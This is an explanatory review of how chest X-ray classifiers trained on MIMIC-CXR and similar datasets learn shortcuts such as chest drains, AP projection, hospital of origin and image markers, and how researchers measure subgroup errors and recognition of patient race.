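# Spurious shortcuts and patient subgroup errors in chest X-ray classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR

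## What is MIMIC-CXR, and how does a model trained on it come to rely on a shortcut?

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. Researchers use it to train and compare classifiers, which are programs that take an X-ray and return a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a list. Two similar collections, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, serve the same purpose. Classifiers trained on this kind of data are known to make certain kinds of errors more often on some groups of patients than on others. They can also base a diagnosis on something in the image that is not a sign of disease, such as a tube that a doctor inserted after making the diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how much this reliance on shortcuts causes the differences in errors between groups,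 and much of the disagreement stems from how the data were produced.

### The patients and their images

To build the dataset described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) searched the hospital's records for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then took every chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital in the same years. This gave 65,379 patients and 227,835 studies, where a study is the image or images that a radiologist described in one report. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, call the collection intensive care data, which doesn't fit this procedure. The collection includes intensive care patients, but they came in through the emergency department like everyone else in it.

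About 66% of the images come from examinations with a PA view (X-rays passing from back to front, usually with the patient standing) and a view from the side. Another 33% come from portable AP examinations, often done at the bedside, in which the X-rays pass from front to back. Some patients are too ill to stand for a PA image, so the projection is a clue to how sick someone is. Text in the image can also be a clue. The team's software blacked out names and dates but kept text about orientation and technique, and the reviewers who checked 6,900 images by hand found markers naming a hospital unit, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit.

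The image files come without race or insurance data. To get these, researchers match patient numbers against MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, did so for 371,858 images and found this make-up:

| Attribute | Share of images with a record (%) |
|---|---|
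| Sex | Male 52.2, female 47.8 |
| Age | 0–20: 2.2; 20–40: 19.5; 40–60: 37.2; 60–80: 34.1; over 80: 7.0 |
| Race or ethnicity | White 67.6, Black 18.6, Hispanic 6.4, Asian 3.2, Native 0.3, other 3.8 |
| Insurance | Medicare 46.1, Medicaid 9.0, other 45.0 |

Around 100,000 X-rays have no race or insurance record, because the hospital collected these data only for patients admitted to intensive care. Comparisons by race on MIMIC-CXR therefore leave out people who were seen only in the emergency department, and probably describe a sicker population than the full collection. The recorded age is the patient's age at first admission, so it can be some years too low for a later image.

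### How a report becomes a row of labels

A rule-based program extracts the training labels from the radiologists' written reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote it for the Stanford data in *CheXpert*, and the MIMIC-CXR team ran it on the Boston reports. It searches the summary section of each report for phrases on a list that radiologists drew up, including abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse). It then uses the grammar of the sentence to classify each mention as positive, uncertain or negative. Some of the uncertainty rules have to run before the negation rules, because otherwise "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would match the rule for "exclude" and be classified as negative. Finally, the program merges the mentions of each condition into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive,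 uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative.

One Stanford report describes old rib fractures and a net-like pattern in the lungs that can accompany infection or chronic scarring. It states that there is no consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or pus), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax. The program returns 1 for lung opacity and fracture, 0 for consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax, and "uncertain" for pneumonia. It leaves edema blank, since the report never mentions it.

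Blanks are very common. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) report in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* that 4.1% of studies are positive for pneumothorax, 18.6% are negative and 0.4% are uncertain. In the remaining three quarters or so, the radiologist didn't mention it. For pneumonia, uncertain labels (7.8%) outnumber positive ones (6.9%). How to treat uncertain labels is a judgement call. On a CheXpert validation set of 200 studies, Irvin and colleagues got better results for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) by counting them as positive, and for consolidation by counting them as negative, though the confidence intervals overlap.

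The label "no finding" has its own rule, which is very important for studying missed disease. Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024) explain in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* that the label is positive only if every other label except "support devices" is negative or unmentioned, so a patient with a tube in the chest and no reported disease counts as having no finding. Certain phrases also block the label, so a report reading "Hyperinflation. No evidence of acute disease." gets no label at all. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe a looser rule, which requires only that no disease label is positive. Under that rule, a patient with possible pneumonia would count as healthy.

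### Training a typical classifier

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a close to standard training method. They split the patients at random into a training set (298,137 images), a validation set (37,300) and a test set (36,421), with no patient in more than one. They shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels and set all negative, uncertain and blank labels to 0. They used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, starting with weights learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Irvin and colleagues had compared this network with three other designs on CheXpert and found it the best. It remains a common baseline. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), for example, build on it in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*.

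*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of such a network. The backbone transforms the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each finding and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. All 14 findings share the backbone and differ only in their weights. The features can therefore contain information, such as a patient's sex, that has no effect on the score for a given finding.

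Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over all training images. If *p* is the score for a finding, the penalty is −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so a wrong score is penalized far more when it is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. The penalty has no term for who the patient is or where in the image the evidence lies. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated images to add variety, stopped after ten passes through the data without improvement on the validation set, and repeated training from five random starting points.

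A decision threshold turns a score into a yes or no. Rafferty and colleagues choose one threshold per finding on the validation set and keep it fixed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues apply the same threshold to all patient groups. Both pick the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which balances catching true cases against avoiding false alarms. The last step is to run the classifier on the held-out test patients and count the results.

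### Counting the errors

Suppose that a classifier looks for pleural effusion in 1,000 test images (the numbers are invented):

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as present | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Marked as absent | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The prevalence of effusion is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The true positive rate is 160/200 = 80% and the false positive rate is 80/800 = 10%. Of the 240 images marked as showing an effusion, 160 do, so the precision is 67%.

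Precision depends on prevalence even when the two error rates do not change. In a group where only 100 of 1,000 people have an effusion, the same error rates give 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and precision drops to 47%. Low prevalence also helps explain why the labelling program had a precision of only 0.382 for "no finding" when a radiologist checked it on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. The team had chosen reports rich in disease, and just 30 were truly free of findings. In the full dataset, about a third of studies carry the label, and the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 0.87.

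Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual frequency of a condition. Of the 240 marked images, 67% have an effusion, so the classifier is calibrated on them if its average score is 0.67 and overconfident if the average is 0.9.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with an effusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold, and random scoring gives 0.5. A classifier that returned only the yes-or-no answers in the table would reach 0.85. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.834 on MIMIC-CXR, averaged over the 14 labels.

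A positive for the "no finding" label means the classifier marks the patient as healthy, so a false positive is a patient who has an abnormality. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call this label's false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate, and compute it within each subgroup *s* as P(marked "no finding" | *s*, abnormality present).

### What counts as a shortcut

Papers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" almost interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the first two. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A chest X-ray classifier has therefore learned a shortcut if it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data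 but is not a sign of the disease.

The blunted angle at the base of a lung with an effusion fails the second condition because it is how the fluid appears on the image, and a classifier ought to use it. A confounder is a common cause of the cue and the disease. Severe illness, for example, keeps a patient in bed for an AP image and also makes an effusion more likely. A confounder explains why the correlation exists, whether or not any model uses it. A label error is a mistake in the reference labels used to score the classifier. Rafferty and colleagues show a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" but carries a positive pneumonia label. A classifier that gives this image a low pneumonia score is right but is marked wrong, and errors like this can also distort comparisons between patient groups.

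Other sources define shortcuts differently. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines them as correlations that are predictive but "not causally related to the target task". *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, adds that they are unstable when the data change. Both definitions fit a ward marker burned into the image, but they don't fit the best-known example very well.

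That example is the chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air of a pneumothorax escape. The disease causes the drain, so the correlation should hold at any hospital that treats pneumothorax this way. Yet Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, class the drain as a treatment artefact. For diagnosis they are surely right, because a patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already, and the classifier is needed for patients who don't have one yet. For a different task, such as counting past cases in an archive, a drain would be good evidence. Classifiers' reliance on drains is well established, for instance by Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14.

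AP projection is harder to judge because it also has a proper use. The heart looks larger on an AP image because it lies farther from the detector, and a careful reader allows for this before calling a heart enlarged. A classifier that makes the same adjustment is using the projection to interpret heart size. If it raises its score for effusion merely because the image came from a bedside machine, it has taken a shortcut. The same network can use projection in both ways.

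Whether a model's use of age counts as a shortcut depends on its task. Disease is much rarer in the young, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* notes that age may be causally linked to the condition in question. The model should therefore use age if its score is meant to estimate how likely the patient is to be ill. But if the score is meant to describe what the image shows, lowering it for a visible effusion because the bones look young is a shortcut, and it harms young patients who are ill. Finding information about age in the model's features doesn't settle whether the model takes this shortcut, since the final layer may ignore that information.

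### A drain that is right three times out of four

Take 1,000 training images, half of them with a pneumothorax. A drain is visible in 75% of the pneumothorax images and in 25% of the others. Kina and Petersen built training sets with these drain proportions from CheXpert and from SIIM-ACR, another pneumothorax dataset. (MIMIC-CXR has no drain label, only the catch-all "support devices".)

| | Drain visible | No drain |
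|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 375 (aligned) | 125 (misaligned) |
| No pneumothorax | 125 (misaligned) | 375 (aligned) |

A rule that predicts pneumothorax whenever the X-ray shows a drain gets the 750 aligned cases right and the 250 misaligned ones wrong, so it is 75% accurate without using any information from the lungs.

Relying on the drain lowers the penalty that standard training minimizes. A classifier with no information does best by scoring every image 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. One that can detect only the drain does best by scoring images 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without, which lowers the average penalty to 0.56. These two scores are the prevalence of pneumothorax in each group. Kina and Petersen describe the problem in the same way, saying that training, without intervention, calibrates each drain group to its own prevalence.

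The drain remains informative unless the evidence from the lungs is conclusive. A drain is three times as common with pneumothorax as without, so seeing one multiplies the odds of disease by 3, and its absence divides them by 3. Suppose a pneumothorax is faint, and the lungs alone give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the diagnosis (assuming they look the same with or without a drain). The odds become 6 to 1 with a drain, a score of 0.86, and 2 to 3 without one, a score of 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore misses the untreated patient. Both scores are correct for data with these proportions, and a classifier that ignored the drain would make more errors on average.

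Equal classes keep the arithmetic simple, but training rewards the shortcut in the same way when disease is rare. At the 4.1% prevalence of pneumothorax in MIMIC-CXR, the same drain frequencies would give a risk of about 11% with a drain and 1.4% without. Real networks may rely on the drain even more than this reasoning implies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* collects evidence that training favours features that are easy to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones, and a large network can memorise the few training cases that contradict the shortcut.

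A random held-out split cannot expose reliance on the shortcut, because its test images come from the same pool as the training images. Three quarters of the pneumothorax cases in the test set will also have drains, and the drain rule will again be 75% accurate. Keeping each patient in only one set prevents the network from recognising individuals but does not remove the correlation. Glocker and colleagues criticise earlier studies of subgroup errors for using test data with the same biases as the training data. If the test set instead has equal numbers in all four cells of the table, the drain rule is right half the time, and on misaligned cases alone it is never right. A DenseNet-121 that Kina and Petersen trained on their CheXpert set reached an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.23 on misaligned ones.

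The usual next step is to test the model on images from another hospital, but the size of any drop in performance is a poor measure of shortcut use. Rafferty and colleagues trained seven networks on MIMIC-CXR and saw AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 fall to between 0.50 and 0.58 on CheXpert. Sutariya and Petersen, using the same two datasets, saw a drop only from 0.764 to 0.742. Such different results suggest that the choice of images, findings and preparation accounts for a good part of any drop. A small drop also doesn't rule out reliance on chest drains, because doctors at Stanford, where the CheXpert images come from, treat pneumothorax with them too.

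## Which objects and imaging conditions do the models mistake for disease?

Researchers test which cues a classifier relies on by comparing its results on images with and without a cue, adding an artificial cue to the training images, or hiding the lungs and checking whether the classifier can still diagnose disease. Most of this work concerns four cues, and less of it uses MIMIC-CXR than one might expect.

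| Cue | Why it accompanies disease | Main datasets tested | Role of MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Doctors insert it to treat a pneumothorax | CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 | None, for lack of drain labels |
| AP projection | Patients too ill to stand get bedside images | CheXpert | External test set |
| Hospital of origin | Hospitals differ in how many patients are ill | ChestX-ray14, Mount Sinai, CheXpert, PadChest | One of four hospitals in a 2023 comparison |
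| Markers and text | Wards and hospitals have their own | COVID-19 collections, MIMIC-CXR | Training images for artificial marks |

### Chest drains

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with a pneumothorax, and tested it on sets of 600 images. Every set contained 300 images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The other 300 all showed a pneumothorax, and the team varied how many of these also showed a drain. With the largest training set, the AUROCs were:

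| Pneumothorax images with a drain | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows on CheXpert was 0.10 with 4,000 training images and 0.08 with 24,000, so adding more data of the same kind barely narrowed it. On ChestX-ray14 the gap was about twice as wide, even though the classifier had not trained on any images from that dataset. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier trained a classifier on ChestX-ray14 that scored 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without.

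Splitting the test set in this way measures performance on patients who haven't been treated yet, which is what a hospital needs to know. It doesn't prove that the drain causes the gap, because patients who get a drain may have had a larger pneumothorax, which is easier to see (though a working drain also shrinks it). The misaligned cases of Kina and Petersen are stronger evidence that the classifier relied on drains, because it usually scored patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. But the correlation in the training set was artificial, so the result shows that a classifier can learn to rely on drains from such data, not how much a typical one does.

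Not every classifier shows the gap. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, used a public test set with labels that radiologists had agreed on. Three earlier models lost between 5.3% and 8.8% of their AUROC when the team left out images with tubes. A DenseNet-121 that the team trained scored 0.941 whether or not those images were included. They had cropped the images to the lungs and checked the training labels against the reports by hand, and either step might have helped. Cropping alone can't explain the result, since another of their networks, which used only small patches from the top and bottom of the lungs, lost 5.8%. The test set also had few pneumothorax cases without tubes, only 39 of 195.

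The drain labels are often rough. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no medical imaging experience label the drains in CheXpert. Kina and Petersen, who recalibrate scores against the drain cue, needed labels for many more images, so they trained a drain detector on the students' labels. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they kept only the images on which it was most confident.

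The claim that classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR rely on drains is an inference, because nobody can repeat the split on that dataset until someone labels its drains. The inference is fairly safe, since the treatment, the networks and the labelling program are much the same as for CheXpert.

The drain remains a standard test case. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses it to check whether a language model can find an unlabelled shortcut. The method splits the internal features of RAD-DINO, an image model for X-rays, into 12,288 simpler ones and keeps the 120 that best separate CheXpert images with pneumothorax from those without. A language model then rates how spurious each is.

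### AP and PA projection

Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, measured how strongly projection goes with disease labels in ChestX-ray14. The analysis covers 112,104 images, of which 44,805 are AP and 67,299 PA. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of each label on an AP image, relative to a PA image, were:

| Label | Odds ratio, AP to PA |
|---|---|
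| Consolidation | 3.27 |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) | 1.90 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.66 |
| Atelectasis | 1.63 |
| Enlarged heart | 1.19 |

The same ratio for drains is 9 in the training sets of Kina and Petersen. Projection is a weaker cue than drains, but it is present in every frontal image.

Part of the association comes from which patients get AP images, and part from the image itself. For example, fluid spreads out behind the lungs when a patient lies flat. ChestX-ray14 has no data on how ill the patients were, so Yayan could not separate the two effects. The analysis also tested no classifier, so it shows that the correlation exists but not that models use it as a shortcut.

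In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, where 3.9% of PA images and 2.1% of AP images are labeled with pneumonia, the reverse of the usual pattern. A classifier that learned this pattern would make errors at a hospital where patients imaged at the bedside, usually with AP images, have more pneumonia.

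A network trained to recognise the projection had an AUROC of 1.0, and another trained to recognise the patient's sex had an AUROC of 0.9997. These results show only that the information is in the image. To find out whether the pneumonia classifier used it, the team trained a small network to guess the projection or sex from the pneumonia score alone. It did much better than chance for projection but no better than chance for sex, which makes sense because pneumonia was about equally common in men and women (2.39% and 2.42%).

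Even a perfect pneumonia detector would give PA images a high score slightly more often, because more of them show pneumonia. But with these prevalences, its output would predict the projection with an AUROC of only about 0.51. A real classifier might also respond to signs of other diseases that are more common in one projection, so the guessing test alone can't show whether it relies on the projection itself.

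The retraining experiment is more convincing. Janizek and colleagues retrained the classifier with a penalty whenever the small network could guess the projection from the classifier's score. The AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.747 on CheXpert but rose from 0.703 to 0.739 on MIMIC-CXR. Using the projection had helped the classifier on the Stanford images but hurt it on the Boston ones, as one would expect of a shortcut. MIMIC-CXR served only as the test set, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR would rely on projection.

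Removing the text that portable machines may print on an image, such as "PORTABLE" or "SEMI-UPRIGHT", would probably not remove the cue. The team mapped the pixels that the projection network depended on and found them all over the image, including inside the lungs.

### The hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) first drew wide attention to the hospital cue in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They combined the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images with images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and kept a third set, from Indiana, for external testing. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside X-rays of inpatients, and the program that labelled the hospital's reports also counted pneumonias that the radiologist had only called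 possible.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Ranking the combined test images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A classifier trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Classifiers trained and tested on a single hospital scored about the same (0.802 and 0.750). Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart.

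The combined classifier scored 0.815 in Indiana, down from 0.931. This drop is an unreliable measure of the damage done by the shortcut, though people often cite it as one, because the classifiers trained on one hospital scored even lower in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756), and only 39 images there showed pneumonia. An experiment that controlled the prevalence gives stronger evidence. The team drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

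| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH in training | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital was associated with pneumonia, the higher the classifier scored on data from the hospitals it had trained on. On the Indiana data, every version trained on unbalanced data scored below the balanced one, though there were too few cases to tell exactly how large the drops were.

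The early COVID-19 classifiers were an extreme case. Developers often took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. Their classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on Spanish images. Even when both classes in the training data came from one Spanish region, the classifiers performed well on images from that region but poorly on images from elsewhere.

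DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test which cues mattered. Technicians mark the patient's left or right side with a small letter, whose style differs between hospitals. When the team swapped the letters of one positive and one negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are individual examples, but they are direct evidence that the edits caused the changes in score.

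The team also found that networks could identify sex and projection at new hospitals almost as well as at the original ones, and that the difference in shoulder position appeared in both of the team's datasets. A shortcut based on any of these can raise the score on an external test, which is a reason to distrust good external results.

Later work has shown that the problem affects ordinary datasets, including MIMIC-CXR. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined pairs of hospitals from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 X-rays. Disease prevalence differs a lot between the datasets. Pneumonia is labelled in 6.8% of MIMIC-CXR images and 2.4% of CheXpert images, while effusion is labelled in 23.2% and 40.3% respectively. The team trained a DenseNet-121 on one hospital and tested it on both, then added training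 data from the second hospital and tested again. For each test, they computed the accuracy on ill and healthy patients at each hospital and took the lowest of the four figures.

Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose on the aligned cases, where the hospital predicted the correct label, and fell on the misaligned ones. This pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier uses the hospital as a cue. The extra data didn't hurt in the other 57% of comparisons, and it almost always helped when the task was to detect an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easy enough to recognize that the classifier relies less on the hospital.

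Careful data collection can also remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

A classifier trained only on MIMIC-CXR can't learn to tell hospitals apart, but it might learn to tell departments apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable images taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the team noticed only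 when they looked through the images by hand. MIMIC-CXR similarly mixes emergency, ward and intensive care patients, and the unit's name appears on some of its images. It is not known whether classifiers trained on it use these differences.

### Artificial marks on MIMIC-CXR images

The effect of a real marker is hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes one ward or hospital from another. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, avoided this problem by adding their own marks to the MIMIC-CXR training images. They gave each of five findings a symbol. On 81% of the images, they printed the symbols of all the findings that were present, on 9% they printed the symbols of the findings that were absent, and they left the remaining 10% unmarked. Each symbol therefore appeared on 81% of images with its finding and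 9% of images without it, so seeing one multiplied the odds of the finding by 9.

The test set was 234 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labelled together. Palepu and Beam prepared a clean version, one with each symbol on the images that had the finding, and one with each symbol on the images that did not. They compared a standard network, a ResNet-50, trained on marked images with the same network trained on clean ones:

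| Training images | Clean test | Helpful marks | Misleading marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Marked | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Marked, then a small clean set | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |

The network trained on marked images did as well as the other network on clean images, so it had learned to recognise disease. But when a mark was present, its predictions almost always followed the mark. A test on clean images would not have revealed this shortcut. Further training on clean images, using a random 1% of the CheXpert training set, hardly weakened it.

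Because the experimenters decided where the marks went, we can be sure the marks caused the errors. The experiment can't show how much classifiers trained on the original MIMIC-CXR images rely on the markers already there. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their marks were probably more strongly correlated with the labels than anything in a typical dataset.

### Hiding the lungs

Splitting the test set or planting a mark requires a researcher to suspect a particular cue, while hiding the lungs requires only a rough idea of where the disease should be visible. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used automatically drawn lung outlines to mask 93,203 PadChest images. They blacked out either the lungs or everything else, following the outline precisely or using a rectangle around it.

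A DenseNet-121 trained on full images detected pleural effusion with an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were removed from the images, but only 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when nothing except the lungs was visible. Another network, trained on images with the entire rectangle around the lungs blacked out, still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 on every finding, including pneumonia.

A radiology resident with five years of experience tried the same task. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five diseases in the experiment. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are removed.

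The experiment shows that a good deal of information about the label lies outside the lungs and that the classifier responds to it, but not that this information is spurious. The fluid of an effusion collects at the edge of the lung, and an automatic outline of the lung may well leave it out, so the image "without lungs" would still show the disease. The rectangle results fit this explanation, since the classifier's AUROC for effusion rose from 0.47 to 0.91 when the team showed it the lungs plus the area immediately around them. A precise outline also reveals the shape of the lung that it hides. A mostly black image is also unlike anything in normal training data, so a low score on it may only reflect that difference.

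Sourget and colleagues mapped which parts of the image raised the score for an enlarged heart and found pacemakers as well as the heart itself. In images without lungs, the map highlighted areas near the image edge for no apparent medical reason.

If the cues outside the lungs are specific to one hospital, networks trained on them should fail at other hospitals. On ChestX-ray14, networks trained on images with the lungs blacked out scored only 0.51 to 0.63, depending on the disease, while the network trained on full images scored 0.56 to 0.72. But the team tested the networks on full images, which put those trained on blacked-out images at a disadvantage. The experiment also did not use MIMIC-CXR, so it provides little evidence about that dataset.

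### Does training on images with reports help?

Many newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of labels. The usual method, CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its report produce similar lists of numbers. The model can then diagnose without labelled examples by checking whether an image is closer to a phrase such as "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings".

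Palepu and Beam trained such a model on their marked MIMIC-CXR images and then on the same small clean set. Its AUROC on images with misleading marks was 0.648, compared with 0.012 for the standard network. The marks still reduced its performance, as its AUROC on clean images was 0.804. Before the clean training, its AUROC with misleading marks was only 0.165. Training on reports made the shortcut weaker and easier to unlearn.

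The advantage may not extend to drains. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) evaluated six published models. On MIMIC-CXR, their AUROCs for pneumothorax ranged from 0.45 for CXR-CLIP to 0.88 for MedCLIP and MedImageInsight. The drain test had to use ChestX-ray14, which has drain labels. Five of the six models did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was CXR-CLIP, but its result is poor evidence of robustness because it couldn't detect pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR.

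The difference probably arises because radiologists mention chest drains in their reports but never mention an artificial symbol. Training a model to match images with reports therefore encourages it to recognise a drain and associate it with the word "pneumothorax", but does little to make it represent the symbol.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of these models, MedCLIP, layer by layer in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. MedCLIP was trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, among other data. The team left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 and measured how far each probe's scores lay from 0.5. The scores stayed close to 0.5 through the first 13 blocks and then moved away from it, most of all for images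 with a pneumothorax. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had found that small, local objects have their effect in late layers, so Pedersen and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of the drain shortcut. This is weak evidence, because a pneumothorax is itself a local feature and the scores also moved for pneumothorax images without a drain.

The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found on the same dataset, but the two may not be comparable. In the MedCLIP test, the drain group also includes 10,494 images labelled as having a drain but no pneumothorax. If a classifier raised its score equally for every image with a drain, the ranking within that group would not change, and the AUROC would not reveal the shortcut. The drain labels for images without a pneumothorax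 are also doubtful, because they came from another network. It labelled 46% of these images as having a drain, which seems far too many, yet when the team looked at five images, three labelled as having no drain did contain one.

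## Can a model read race, sex or age from a chest X-ray, and does it use them to diagnose?

A network can recognise a patient's recorded race, sex and approximate age from a chest X-ray. It is much harder to determine whether a classifier trained to detect disease uses this information. The evidence so far suggests that classifiers use age a good deal and sex very little. The evidence for race is mixed, and whether classifiers use it seems to depend on the disease.

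### Recognising race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. These are the AUROCs for telling each group from the other two:

| Trained on | Tested on | Asian | Black | White |
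|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Emory | 0.914 | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Emory | MIMIC-CXR | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Radiologists had generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. The networks identified race nearly as well at other hospitals, so they can't depend mainly on one hospital's practices. The researchers treat race as a social and legal category rather than a biological one, which makes the result harder to explain.

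Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations for how networks recognise race from chest X-rays. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55 on CheXpert. Disease labels predicted it with an AUROC of 0.61 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 on CheXpert. A network also recognised race about as well in MIMIC-CXR images labelled "no finding" as in the full set. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of 0.65 on the Emory data.

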